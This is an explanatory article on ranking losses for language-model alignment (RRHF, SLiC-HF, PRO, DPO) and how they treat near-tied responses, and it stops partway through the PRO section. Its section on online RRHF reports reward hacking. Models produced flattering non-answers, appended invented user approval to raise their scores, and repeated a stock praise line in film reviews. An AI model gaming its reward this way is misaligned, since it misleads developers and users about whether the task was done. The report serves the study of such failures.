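# Ranking losses for aligning language models from lists of responses, and how they handle near-ties

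## What it means to train a language model from ranked responses

A ranking loss is an objective for training a language model on several responses to the same prompt, ranked by quality. Language models first learn from very large collections of text. Developers then train them further so that their answers suit users, a step called alignment. One way to align a model is to sample a handful of responses to a prompt, have people or a scoring model rank them, and adjust the model until the probabilities it assigns to the responses follow the ranking. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compare the responses two at a time. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) presents PRO, a method that works on the list as a whole.

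A strict ranking puts one response above another even when no one can tell which is better. How such a pair affects training depends on the loss and its two inputs, which are the probability the model gives each response and the judgment that determines each response's place in the list.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these conditional probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

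$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $\pi$ the model. No probability exceeds 1, so every log-probability in the sum is zero or negative, and adding a token can never raise the total. A 20-token response with an average log-probability of −1.10 per token has a total of −22. A 40-token response with the same average has a total of −44, which makes it about 3.6 billion times less probable. Models also tend to underestimate the likelihood of longer sentences, as Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*.

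The usual correction is to divide the total by the length. Yuan and colleagues score each response this way, by its mean log-probability:

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Both responses above now score −1.10. However, this score is the log of the geometric mean of the token probabilities rather than the log-probability of the response, and including many predictable tokens can raise it.

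In an invented example, four responses to one prompt, A to D, are each 20 tokens long. A reward model, a network that predicts human judgments of quality, has given each response a reward score.

| Response | Reward score | Mean log-probability | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.10 | −22 |
| B | 1.9 | −1.00 | −20 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.30 | −26 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.25 | −25 |

The reward scores rank the responses A, B, C, D. The model's probabilities rank them B, A, D, C, and dividing by length does not change that order because the lengths are equal. The two rankings differ on two of the six pairs. The model makes B about 7.4 times as probable as A, and D about 2.7 times as probable as C. A loss that follows the reward ranking pushes the model toward reversing both pairs, even though the reward scores of A and B differ by only 0.1, while those of C and D differ by 1.5.

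### The pipeline that ranking losses were meant to simplify

Most early work on alignment used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict the log odds that one summary was better than the other. Reinforcement learning then trained the summarizer to produce summaries with high rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

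Their pipeline has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce responses that people wrote to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labelers rank several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns from the rankings. The third stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO raises or lowers the probability of that response depending on whether the score was better or worse than expected. A penalty for moving away from the SFT model keeps the policy (the model under training) from drifting into text that gets high scores only because the reward model scores it incorrectly.

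Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But PPO keeps four models in memory, according to Yuan and colleagues: the policy, a value model that estimates the expected reward, the reward model, and a frozen reference model for the penalty. They say their own method needs one or two. Zhao and colleagues note in the SLiC-HF paper that the value and reward networks can be as large as the policy, and that generating text inside the training loop slows every step. A ranking loss avoids most of this, because developers can sample and rank the responses beforehand and then train much as they would in SFT.

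The comparison with four models dates from 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes newer reinforcement-learning methods, such as RLOO and GRPO, that estimate the expected reward without a separate value model. This removes part of the saving that ranking losses once offered.

### From scores to choices

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with the choices people make. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

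$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over all pairs, where $w$ marks the winner and $l$ the loser. With the example scores, the model predicts that people would choose A over D 95.3 percent of the time and A over C 81.8 percent of the time, but A over B only 52.5 percent of the time.

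The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", since the two probabilities always add up to 1. It also rules out cycles, in which people mostly prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that human preferences do show such cycles, for instance when different qualities decide different comparisons.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the rule to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the full list, remove it, pick the best of the remainder, and continue to the end. For $K$ responses in the order $y_1,\dots,y_K$ the probability is

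$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, the product has two factors. The first is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the second is $e^{r(x,y_2)}/e^{r(x,y_2)}=1$ because only one response is left to pick.

In the example, A comes first with probability 0.459. B is then the best of the remaining three with probability 0.768, and C beats D with probability 0.818. The product of these, 28.8 percent, is the probability of the order A, B, C, D. The order with A and B swapped is almost as likely, at 26.7 percent. So even if the reward scores are exactly right, the "correct" ranking turns up less than a third of the time.

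### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known way of training on preferences without reinforcement learning, and a useful point of comparison for the ranking losses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the RLHF objective, which is to earn high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that best meets this objective has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

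$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective holds the policy to the reference. $Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt. It therefore cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

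$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs in the data. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The step is larger where the policy, measured against the reference, has the pair in the wrong order. DPO uses total log-probabilities, not means. SimPO, a later variant that Raheja and Pochhi also cover, replaces them with mean log-probabilities and drops the reference model.

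Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference. Both ratios are then 1, so the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair, whatever the reward scores. In the example, A over B and A over D start with the same loss and weight. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a Plackett-Luce version for complete rankings, which likewise uses the order of the responses but not the gaps between their reward scores.

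### Where ranked lists come from

The most direct way to get ranked responses is to have people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same list are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

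A reward model is a cheaper way to rank responses, because it can score any number of them, and sorting by score produces the list. The responses need not come from the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues allow a mixture of that model's own samples, outputs from other models such as ChatGPT, and text written by people.

The third source is a pairwise judge, a model that takes two responses and picks the better one. In the SLiC-HF experiments, Zhao and colleagues ran such a judge as a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it compares the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and then the two winners, which takes three calls and yields three pairs. In the example, if A and C win their first matches, the judge never compares B with C, A with D, or B with D, so the tournament produces a winner and a partial order rather than a full ranking.

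None of these sources is very precise. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, SLiC-HF's pairwise judge matched the human choice 73.2 percent of the time, and a reward model matched it 71.3 percent of the time. These averages combine easy and hard pairs, so they don't show which pairs produced the disagreements, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that disagreement is most likely where the scores are closest.

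Two responses with equal scores form an exact tie. A near-tie is a pair whose quality differs by less than the scorer can reliably detect, as A and B in the example are meant to. A forced order is a strict ranking imposed on responses that are tied or nearly tied. Reward models routinely produce forced orders because their decimal scores are almost never equal. Any judge that must pick a winner routinely produces them too.

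Near-ties can be common, though their frequency depends largely on how similar the candidates are. When Yuan and colleagues had annotators compare RRHF's responses with those of a PPO model, with "tie" as an option, 48 percent of the comparisons were ties. In Zhao and colleagues' four-way comparison of human reference summaries and three models of clearly unequal quality, only 4 percent of the verdicts were "same". Lists sampled from a single model are probably closer to the RRHF and PPO comparison.

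### Origins in summarization

Alignment research took the idea of training a model's probabilities to follow a ranking from work on text summarization. Summarizers were traditionally trained to reproduce one reference summary per document. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, observed that this doesn't teach a model which of two summaries is better when both differ from the reference. They used BART, a widely used summarization model, to generate candidate summaries of news articles, then ranked the candidates by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference. BART gave the best candidate a higher probability than the worst in only 54.8 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

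Liu and colleagues addressed this with a hinge loss, which is zero once the better candidate leads by a set margin and grows linearly as the lead falls below it. The margin grew with the difference in rank, so adjacent candidates needed a small lead and the first and last needed a large one. Candidates one rank apart needed the same lead whether their ROUGE scores were far apart or almost identical. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose to 79.6 percent after training. They also found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer generate usable summaries, so they kept the ordinary SFT loss on the reference alongside it. RRHF and SLiC-HF both keep a similar SFT term.

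The original SLiC, short for sequence likelihood calibration, followed later in 2022. Zhao and colleagues ranked candidates by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the reference text. They compared several losses on four summarization datasets, and every loss improved on fine-tuning alone. A hinge loss with the same margin for every pair raised the average ROUGE score by 4.27 percent. A version that shrank the margin as two candidates came closer in quality, and so required almost no lead on a near-tie, raised it by 3.63 percent. This is one early result against taking the size of the quality gap into account, though the difference is small and ROUGE is a crude measure of quality.

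Scoring summaries by their similarity to a reference penalizes those that improve on it, because they differ from it. The alignment methods of 2023 kept the ranking loss but ranked responses by human preferences, either directly or through a model that predicts them.

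## Training with pairwise hinge losses: RRHF and SLiC

RRHF and SLiC-HF both split a ranked list into pairs and apply a hinge loss to each pair. They differ in how they score a response, how far the better response must outscore the worse one, and which pairs they train on. These choices determine how strongly a near-tie affects the model.

### RRHF step by step

RRHF is short for "rank responses to align human feedback". For each prompt, developers collect $k$ responses from any mixture of sources, and a person or a reward model gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$. The model under training then computes its mean log-probability $p_i$ for each response. The ranking loss covers every pair with different scores:

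$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)$$

In each pair, $j$ is the better response. If its mean log-probability is at least as high as that of $i$, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise, the pair adds the difference between the two.

Yuan and colleagues add an SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, $y_{\text{top}}$, and give the two parts equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}-\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_{\text{top},t}\mid x,\,y_{\text{top},<t})$$

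In BRIO, Liu and colleagues got their best results by weighting the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the SFT loss. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 10 and 100 in preliminary runs, and both made RRHF worse.

In the four-response example, two pairs are in the wrong order. The near-tie, A and B, adds 0.10 to the ranking loss, and C and D add 0.05. The near-tie therefore accounts for two-thirds of the ranking loss of 0.15.

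The near-tie contributes half of the gradient. A hinge loss is linear below its threshold, so its slope is the same whether a pair is slightly or badly out of order, and the size of the reward gap does not affect it. The ranking loss therefore pushes A and C up and B and D down with equal force. It pushes B down as hard as D, even though B's reward of 1.9 is nearly the highest in the list and D's is −1.0. It also pushes C up, although C is clearly worse than B.

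RRHF limits the damage by not requiring a margin. Its loss on the pair falls to zero once A is as probable per token as B.

The near-tie also affects the SFT part of the loss. A has the highest score in the list, by 0.1, so the SFT loss trains the model to reproduce A but not B. In the published equations, this effect is much stronger than that of the ranking loss, because the SFT loss is summed over tokens, giving 22 for A, while the ranking loss uses means. A small increase in the log-probability of one token in A lowers the SFT loss by the same amount, but lowers the ranking loss by only a twentieth of that. If an implementation averages the SFT loss over tokens, the SFT part is 1.10 and the two losses have equal effects on A. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes RRHF among the "SFT-like" methods, which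 fits the published equations.

The ranking loss excludes exact ties because it covers only pairs in which one score is strictly lower. Raising B's score from 1.9 to 2.0 would create a tie and reduce the ranking loss from 0.15 to 0.05, but at 1.999 the loss would still be 0.15.

### The margin that RRHF leaves out

BRIO's hinge loss required the candidate ranked $i$ to score at least $(j-i)\lambda$ higher than a worse candidate ranked $j$. Yuan and colleagues dropped this margin because they got good results without it and because tuning $\lambda$ takes time. The second reason is plausible, since Liu and colleagues searched values from 0.00001 to 1 and settled on 0.001 for two of their datasets and 0.1 for the third. On the third dataset, they also divided the log-probabilities by a different power of the length, which changes the scale of the scores that the margin separates.

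Yuan and colleagues do not report comparing RRHF with and without a margin. The closest evidence comes from the original SLiC experiments of 2022, in which Zhao and colleagues compared BRIO's loss, whose margin grows with rank, with a hinge loss that used the same margin for every pair. BRIO's loss raised the average ROUGE score by 3.49 percent, and the constant margin raised it by 4.27 percent. Neither loss had a margin of zero, so the comparison does not show whether using a margin helps.

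With $\lambda=0.1$ on the mean log-probabilities of the example, A and B would add 0.20 instead of 0.10. C and D would add 0.15. A and D, which are three ranks apart and would need a lead of 0.3, would also add 0.15, bringing the total to 0.50. Dropping the margin halves the near-tie's contribution but raises its share of the loss from 40 to 67 percent, because the other pairs' contributions shrink even more.

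### SLiC-HF and its constant margin

SLiC-HF applies a hinge loss with a fixed margin $\delta$ to one pair at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the SFT term, which is unrelated to BRIO's margin. The target $y_{\text{ref}}$ is either a human-written reference or the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues use the SFT term to keep the model close to its starting point without storing a second copy of the model in memory.

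They set the margin to 1.0. Since the loss uses natural logarithms of whole-response probabilities, the better response must be at least $e\approx2.7$ times as probable as the worse one. The final runs of the original SLiC work used a margin of 10, which requires a factor of about 22,000. The table applies RRHF's ranking loss and both versions of SLiC's hinge to all six pairs of the example.

| Pair, better response first | Reward gap | RRHF | SLiC, margin 1 | SLiC, margin 10 |
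|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.10 | 3 | 12 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, D | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B, C | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B, D | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C, D | 1.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | | 0.15 | 5 | 45 |

With a margin of 1, the total loss is 5, of which the pair A and B contributes 3. A's total log-probability is −22 and B's is −20, so A has to gain 3 relative to B to reach the margin. B starts out 7.4 times as probable as A, and A has to end up 2.7 times as probable as B. Their relative probability has to change by a factor of about 20 for a reward difference of 0.1. RRHF's loss on the same pair reaches zero once the model scores the two equally.

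Raising the margin from 1 to 10 increases the loss on the near-tie from 3 to 12, but it also pushes B's log-probability up instead of down. At a margin of 1, only two pairs are active, and B appears in them only as the lower-ranked response. At a margin of 10, all six pairs are active, and B is the lower-ranked response in one and the higher-ranked response in two. The four responses receive net pushes of +3, +1, −1 and −3, in order of rank. A large margin therefore requires a large lead even in a near-tie, but when the loss covers every pair, comparisons with clearly worse responses can keep the runner-up from being pushed down.

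### Length, and what later papers call SLiC

Unlike RRHF, SLiC-HF uses the probability of the whole response without dividing by length, as in the original SLiC paper. The hinge therefore applies to totals, so the required lead per token shrinks as responses get longer. A margin of 1 corresponds to 0.05 per token in a 20-token response and 0.005 per token in a 200-token response.

Unequal lengths have a larger effect. Suppose that people prefer a 40-token response to a 20-token one, and that the model gives both a mean log-probability of −1.10. RRHF's loss is zero because the means are equal. SLiC compares the totals, −44 and −22, so its loss with a margin of 1 is 23, and training keeps raising the longer response's probability relative to the shorter one's until it has removed the entire length penalty.

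Training on total log-probabilities appears to make a model's probabilities more comparable across lengths. Zhao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by turning off length normalization, the usual correction for length, when the models generated text. This lowered the fine-tuned models' average ROUGE score by 5.15 percent. After SLiC training, normalization made little difference, with an improvement over the fine-tuned baseline of 3.31 percent without it and 3.42 percent with it.

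In later papers the name "SLiC" often refers to another loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses it for a hinge loss on probabilities measured relative to a reference model, and describes the result as a hinge variant of DPO. The version in *Cal-DPO* (2024) can be written as

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

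There are further variants. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) starts from SLiC-HF's hinge and adds a smoothed regularization term.

The difference matters for near-ties. As with DPO, every pair normally starts with the same loss, here exactly 1. The total in the example is 6, and the pair A and B accounts for one-sixth of it instead of three-fifths. All six pairs are active, so B goes up at first. A result for "SLiC" in a paper from 2024 or later may therefore be weak evidence about the loss that Zhao and colleagues used.

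### Which pairs the hinge ignores

Once a pair meets the margin, its hinge term no longer affects training. *3D-Properties* (2024), a study of weaknesses in DPO, gives the gradients for a version of SLiC whose SFT target is the better response. While the better response's lead is below the margin, the loss raises its probability and lowers that of the worse response. Beyond the margin, the gradient on the worse response is zero and only the SFT term remains. By contrast, the gradient of DPO's logistic loss shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero.

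The cut-off filters the training data. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair changes the model's performance on held-out preferences. For SLiC, the estimate is zero for every pair that already meets the margin. The filter depends on the model's probabilities and not on the quality of the responses. In the example, it discards A over D, which has a reward gap of 3.0, and keeps A over B, which has a gap of 0.1. This is reasonable if the model has already learned the first comparison and the second is informative, but much less so if the order of A and B is arbitrary.

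*RePO* (2025) offers a theoretical argument for hinge-type losses. The ideal measure of ranking errors would be the 0–1 loss, which counts the pairs in the wrong order, but it has no slope for an optimizer to follow. The hinge at zero, which has the same shape as RRHF's loss, is the closest convex function lying below the 0–1 loss on a bounded range, up to a scale factor. The logistic loss does not have this property. The paper concludes that minimizing the hinge leads to the same optimum as minimizing the number of errors. This result applies to the score differences themselves and does not guarantee the same outcome in actual training, because a neural network's scores depend on its weights in a far more complicated way. The 0–1 loss is also a questionable ideal when near-ties are forced into an order, because it counts a misordered near-tie as a full error.

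*Cal-DPO* mentions a more modest advantage of hinge losses. They need only a winner and a loser, whereas DPO's derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They can therefore be used on preferences that Bradley-Terry rules out, such as cycles, though no model can satisfy every pair in a cycle.

### RRHF on the Helpful and Harmless data

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF in 2023 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where each conversation has one response that people chose and one they rejected. Their main starting model was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For each prompt, they usually combined four samples from the starting model with the two responses in the dataset, which gave up to 15 pairs. A public reward model trained on the same dataset supplied the scores for both training and automatic evaluation.

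The reward model gave the human-chosen responses an average score of −1.24 and the rejected ones −1.48. Alpaca scored −1.18 before further training. PPO raised this to −1.03, and RRHF also averaged −1.03 over three runs (−1.01, −1.02 and −1.05). The RRHF runs used diverse beam search, which looks for several probable responses that differ from one another. With top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the more probable candidates, RRHF reached −0.96. This is arguably the fairer comparison because PPO also used top-p sampling, though the paper reports no repeat runs for it.

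The ranking loss accounts for most of the gain in reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and trained only on the best response in each list, the reward was −1.14, an improvement of 0.04 over Alpaca. With the full loss on the same data, the reward was −1.03, an improvement of 0.15. The full loss also made the model's probabilities agree with human choices more often. Alpaca gave the chosen response a higher mean log-probability than the rejected one in 45.1 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance. After RRHF the figure was 61.8 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for the reward model that supplied the ranking.

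The human evaluation found no clear difference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. Against the human-chosen responses in the dataset, it won 59, lost 11 and tied 30. The annotators also labeled 30 shared pairs to measure their agreement. On average, two annotators gave the same verdict on 57.7 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 15.6 percent. On the remaining 26.7 percent, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Forcing both to pick a winner would have hidden most of this disagreement.

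Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a "best-of-$n$ learner", meaning that the trained model's average reward comes close to that of the best response in each training list. Their results for Alpaca mostly bear this out:

| Training responses | Average reward | Average of the best in each list | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset responses only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
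| Both, beam search | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Both, diverse beam search | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Second round, new samples | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Third round, new samples | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The quality of the samples thus limits what RRHF can achieve. LLaMA, Alpaca and a further fine-tuned Alpaca all reached −1.31 when trained on only the dataset's two responses, although their own samples differed widely in quality.

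In the second and third rounds, Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses from the model they had just trained. The gap between the last two columns grows from 0.07 to 0.29, partly because some models learned to continue past their answer with an invented exchange in which a user declares the response harmless and helpful. Yuan and colleagues cut off such text when they evaluated the models but left it in the training samples, where it raised the scores.

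A second round improved the responses slightly. In 100 human comparisons, the second-round model beat the first-round model 10 times and tied 90 times. Lists that mix samples from two such models would consist mostly of near-ties.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model called Wombat on lists of five responses. ChatGPT scored each response from 1 to 5 for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of the four scores was the reward. Only 17 sums are possible, so some pairs must have been exact ties, which RRHF's ranking loss skipped. On an 80-question test, Wombat scored 616 points to Alpaca's 567 in one comparison and 548 to ChatGPT's 669 in another.

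### Reward hacking in the online version

RRHF is usually an offline method, so developers collect all responses before training starts. Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version, in which the current model writes new responses during training and the reward model scores them immediately. They updated the sampling model every 32 training steps.

The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, which was 1.58 above that of the responses people had chosen and 1.31 above that of the best of four samples from Alpaca. When Yuan and colleagues read the outputs, they found friendly text that thanked the user and offered more help but did not answer the question. Perplexity, which is higher when a separate language model assigns a text lower probability, had risen from about 14 to 64.

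The online loop causes this failure. In the offline version, text that the reward model overrates can affect training only if it is already among the samples. In the online version, once the model happens to write an overrated response, that response ranks first in the list and both parts of the loss make it more probable, so the next batch contains more responses like it. PPO slows this process by penalizing movement away from the starting model. RRHF has no such penalty, which Yuan and colleagues left out because fixed samples made it unnecessary.

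With a small penalty added to the reward, the average reward settled at −0.86 with a perplexity of 20. That average is better than PPO's or offline RRHF's, as measured by the reward model. But the penalty requires keeping a reference model in memory and tuning another setting, and online training took about 30 hours instead of four to six.

Perplexity does not always reveal the problem. In a second experiment, a small model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Online RRHF without a penalty reached a reward of 0.990, versus 0.861 offline, and perplexity stayed at 32. But the model had learned to end many reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

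Offline training reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO, SLiC and a related method, IPO. Over-optimization, in which further training on the preferences makes the model worse, appeared consistently across all three methods and all model sizes.

### Where SLiC-HF gets its pairs

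Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of supplying pairs. In the first, which they call sample-rank, the fine-tuned model writes eight responses to each prompt and a second model ranks them. If the second model is a pairwise judge, the knockout tournament yields $m-1$ pairs from $m$ responses, so eight responses give 7 of the 28 possible pairs. If it is a reward model, it scores every response, and the researchers draw $m$ pairs from the list.

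A tournament saves computation, but if the judge is consistent, it always pairs the top two responses, even when they are nearly tied, because the second-best can lose only to the best. Suppose the judge in the example follows the reward scores. If A plays B in the first round, the three pairs are A over B, C over D and A over C, and SLiC's loss with a margin of 1 is 5, the same as for all six pairs. Under either of the other two draws, A and B meet in the final, and the loss is 3, all of it from the near-tie.

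The second way, SLiC-HF-direct, trains directly on the human comparisons. It needs no sampling and no ranking model, which makes it almost as simple as fine-tuning. The comparisons came from earlier work on learning to summarize from human feedback, and other models generated the summaries being compared.

In direct training, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Sample-rank, which trains on the model's own samples, converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the text used in direct training, which comes from other models, is too different from what their own model would write, but they did not test this. Using total log-probabilities may contribute, because a pair in which people preferred the longer summary keeps adding to the loss until training has made up for the difference in length. This cannot be the only cause, since sample-rank uses the same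 loss.

They dealt with the problem by using the ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, a version of the language model saved partway through training. Summaries from that checkpoint averaged 41 words. The direct method was meant to avoid using a ranking model, but this solution requires one, though only for evaluation.

### SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries

The 2023 experiments used T5 models to summarize Reddit posts. The summarizer had 770 million parameters and the ranking model had 11 billion. The main automatic measure was the ranker win rate, the share of summaries that the ranking model ranked above the human-written reference.

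| Method | Words per summary | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF sample-rank, reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF sample-rank, pairwise judge | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The pairwise judge chose the best of eight samples in the third row, and the SFT term used human references in the last two rows. Replacing the references with the model's best samples raised the win rate by only about one point with the reward model and lowered it by about as much with the pairwise judge. SLiC-HF can therefore do without human-written references at this stage.

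As with RRHF, training the model to compare good responses with worse ones improved it more than training it to imitate the best one. Further SFT on the winner of each tournament reached a 65 percent win rate, while SLiC-HF with the same judge reached 86 percent. The second figure somewhat overstates SLiC-HF's performance, because the judge that ranked the training samples also graded the results. This could explain part of its four-point advantage over the version trained with a reward model.

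Human raters confirmed the main result. For each of 100 posts, Zhao and colleagues asked raters to choose the best summary from the reference and the outputs of three models. Raters chose SLiC-HF in 73 percent of cases, the reference in 13 percent, and SFT and further SFT in 5 percent each. They also judged 96.6 percent of SLiC-HF's summaries factually correct, the highest share, though the others were all above 94 percent.

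Another test compared SLiC-HF with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from the earlier summarization work. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 56 percent of the time when the reward model had ranked its training samples, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 66 percent of the time when the pairwise judge had ranked them. But in the 66 percent result, SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 37 words to PPO's 33, and the two performed similarly once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. The pairwise judge was also larger than PPO's reward model, although the summarizer was much smaller than the PPO model.

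### More candidates per prompt

Training with more candidates per prompt made little difference to the ranker win rate. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 8 to 64, which raises the number of tournament pairs from 7 to 63, the win rate went from 86.21 to 86.41 percent and the summaries grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words. The win rate still had room to improve, since increasing the summarizer's size to 11 billion parameters, with eight candidates, raised it to 96.10 percent.

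The experiment does not show why the extra samples helped so little. One likely reason is that 64 samples from one model are closer in quality than eight, so more of the comparisons are near-ties. The best of the 64 should still be better than the best of eight, but the longer list helps only to the extent that the judge can tell the samples apart, and this judge agreed with people on only 73 percent of pairs overall.

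## Training with a listwise loss: PRO

Preference Ranking Optimization, or PRO, compares the best response in a list with all the others at once. It then removes that response and repeats the comparison with the next best, until only one response is left. Song, Yu and colleagues proposed the method in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. They argue that splitting a ranking into pairs, as RRHF does, misses the order of the list as a whole.

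### From two responses to a full ranking

Song and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models. Instead of a separate network's scores, they use the language model's own mean log-probabilities, as RRHF does. If $p_k$ is the mean log-probability of the response ranked $k$-th, the loss for a list of two is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{p_1}}{e^{p_1}+e^{p_2}}$$

This is a logistic loss on the difference $p_1-p_2$. Like DPO's loss, and unlike RRHF's hinge, it never stops pushing the two apart.

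The next step puts the whole list in the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{p_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{p_i}}$$

This has the same form as InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick one correct item out of many. It makes the best response more probable relative to the others but ignores how the others are ordered. In the four-response example, swapping C and D in the ranking would not change its value.

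To use the full ranking, PRO drops the top response, treats the second-best as the one to pick from the remainder, and continues down the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}$$

The sum stops at $n-1$ because the last response has no competitors. The loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking, with mean log-probabilities in place of reward scores. Song and colleagues noticed the match after deriving the loss from pairwise comparisons. They also point out that the Plackett-Luce model is usually used to estimate one score for each item in a fixed set from many rankings of those items, whereas in PRO the responses differ for every prompt and a single language model has to supply all the scores.

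The Plackett-Luce version of DPO uses the same loss but scores each response by its log-probability relative to a reference model. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, as it does for a single pair. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this version in online training, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) combines it with other measures of how far the policy has moved from its reference.

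### The SFT term

Like RRHF, PRO adds an SFT loss on the top response:

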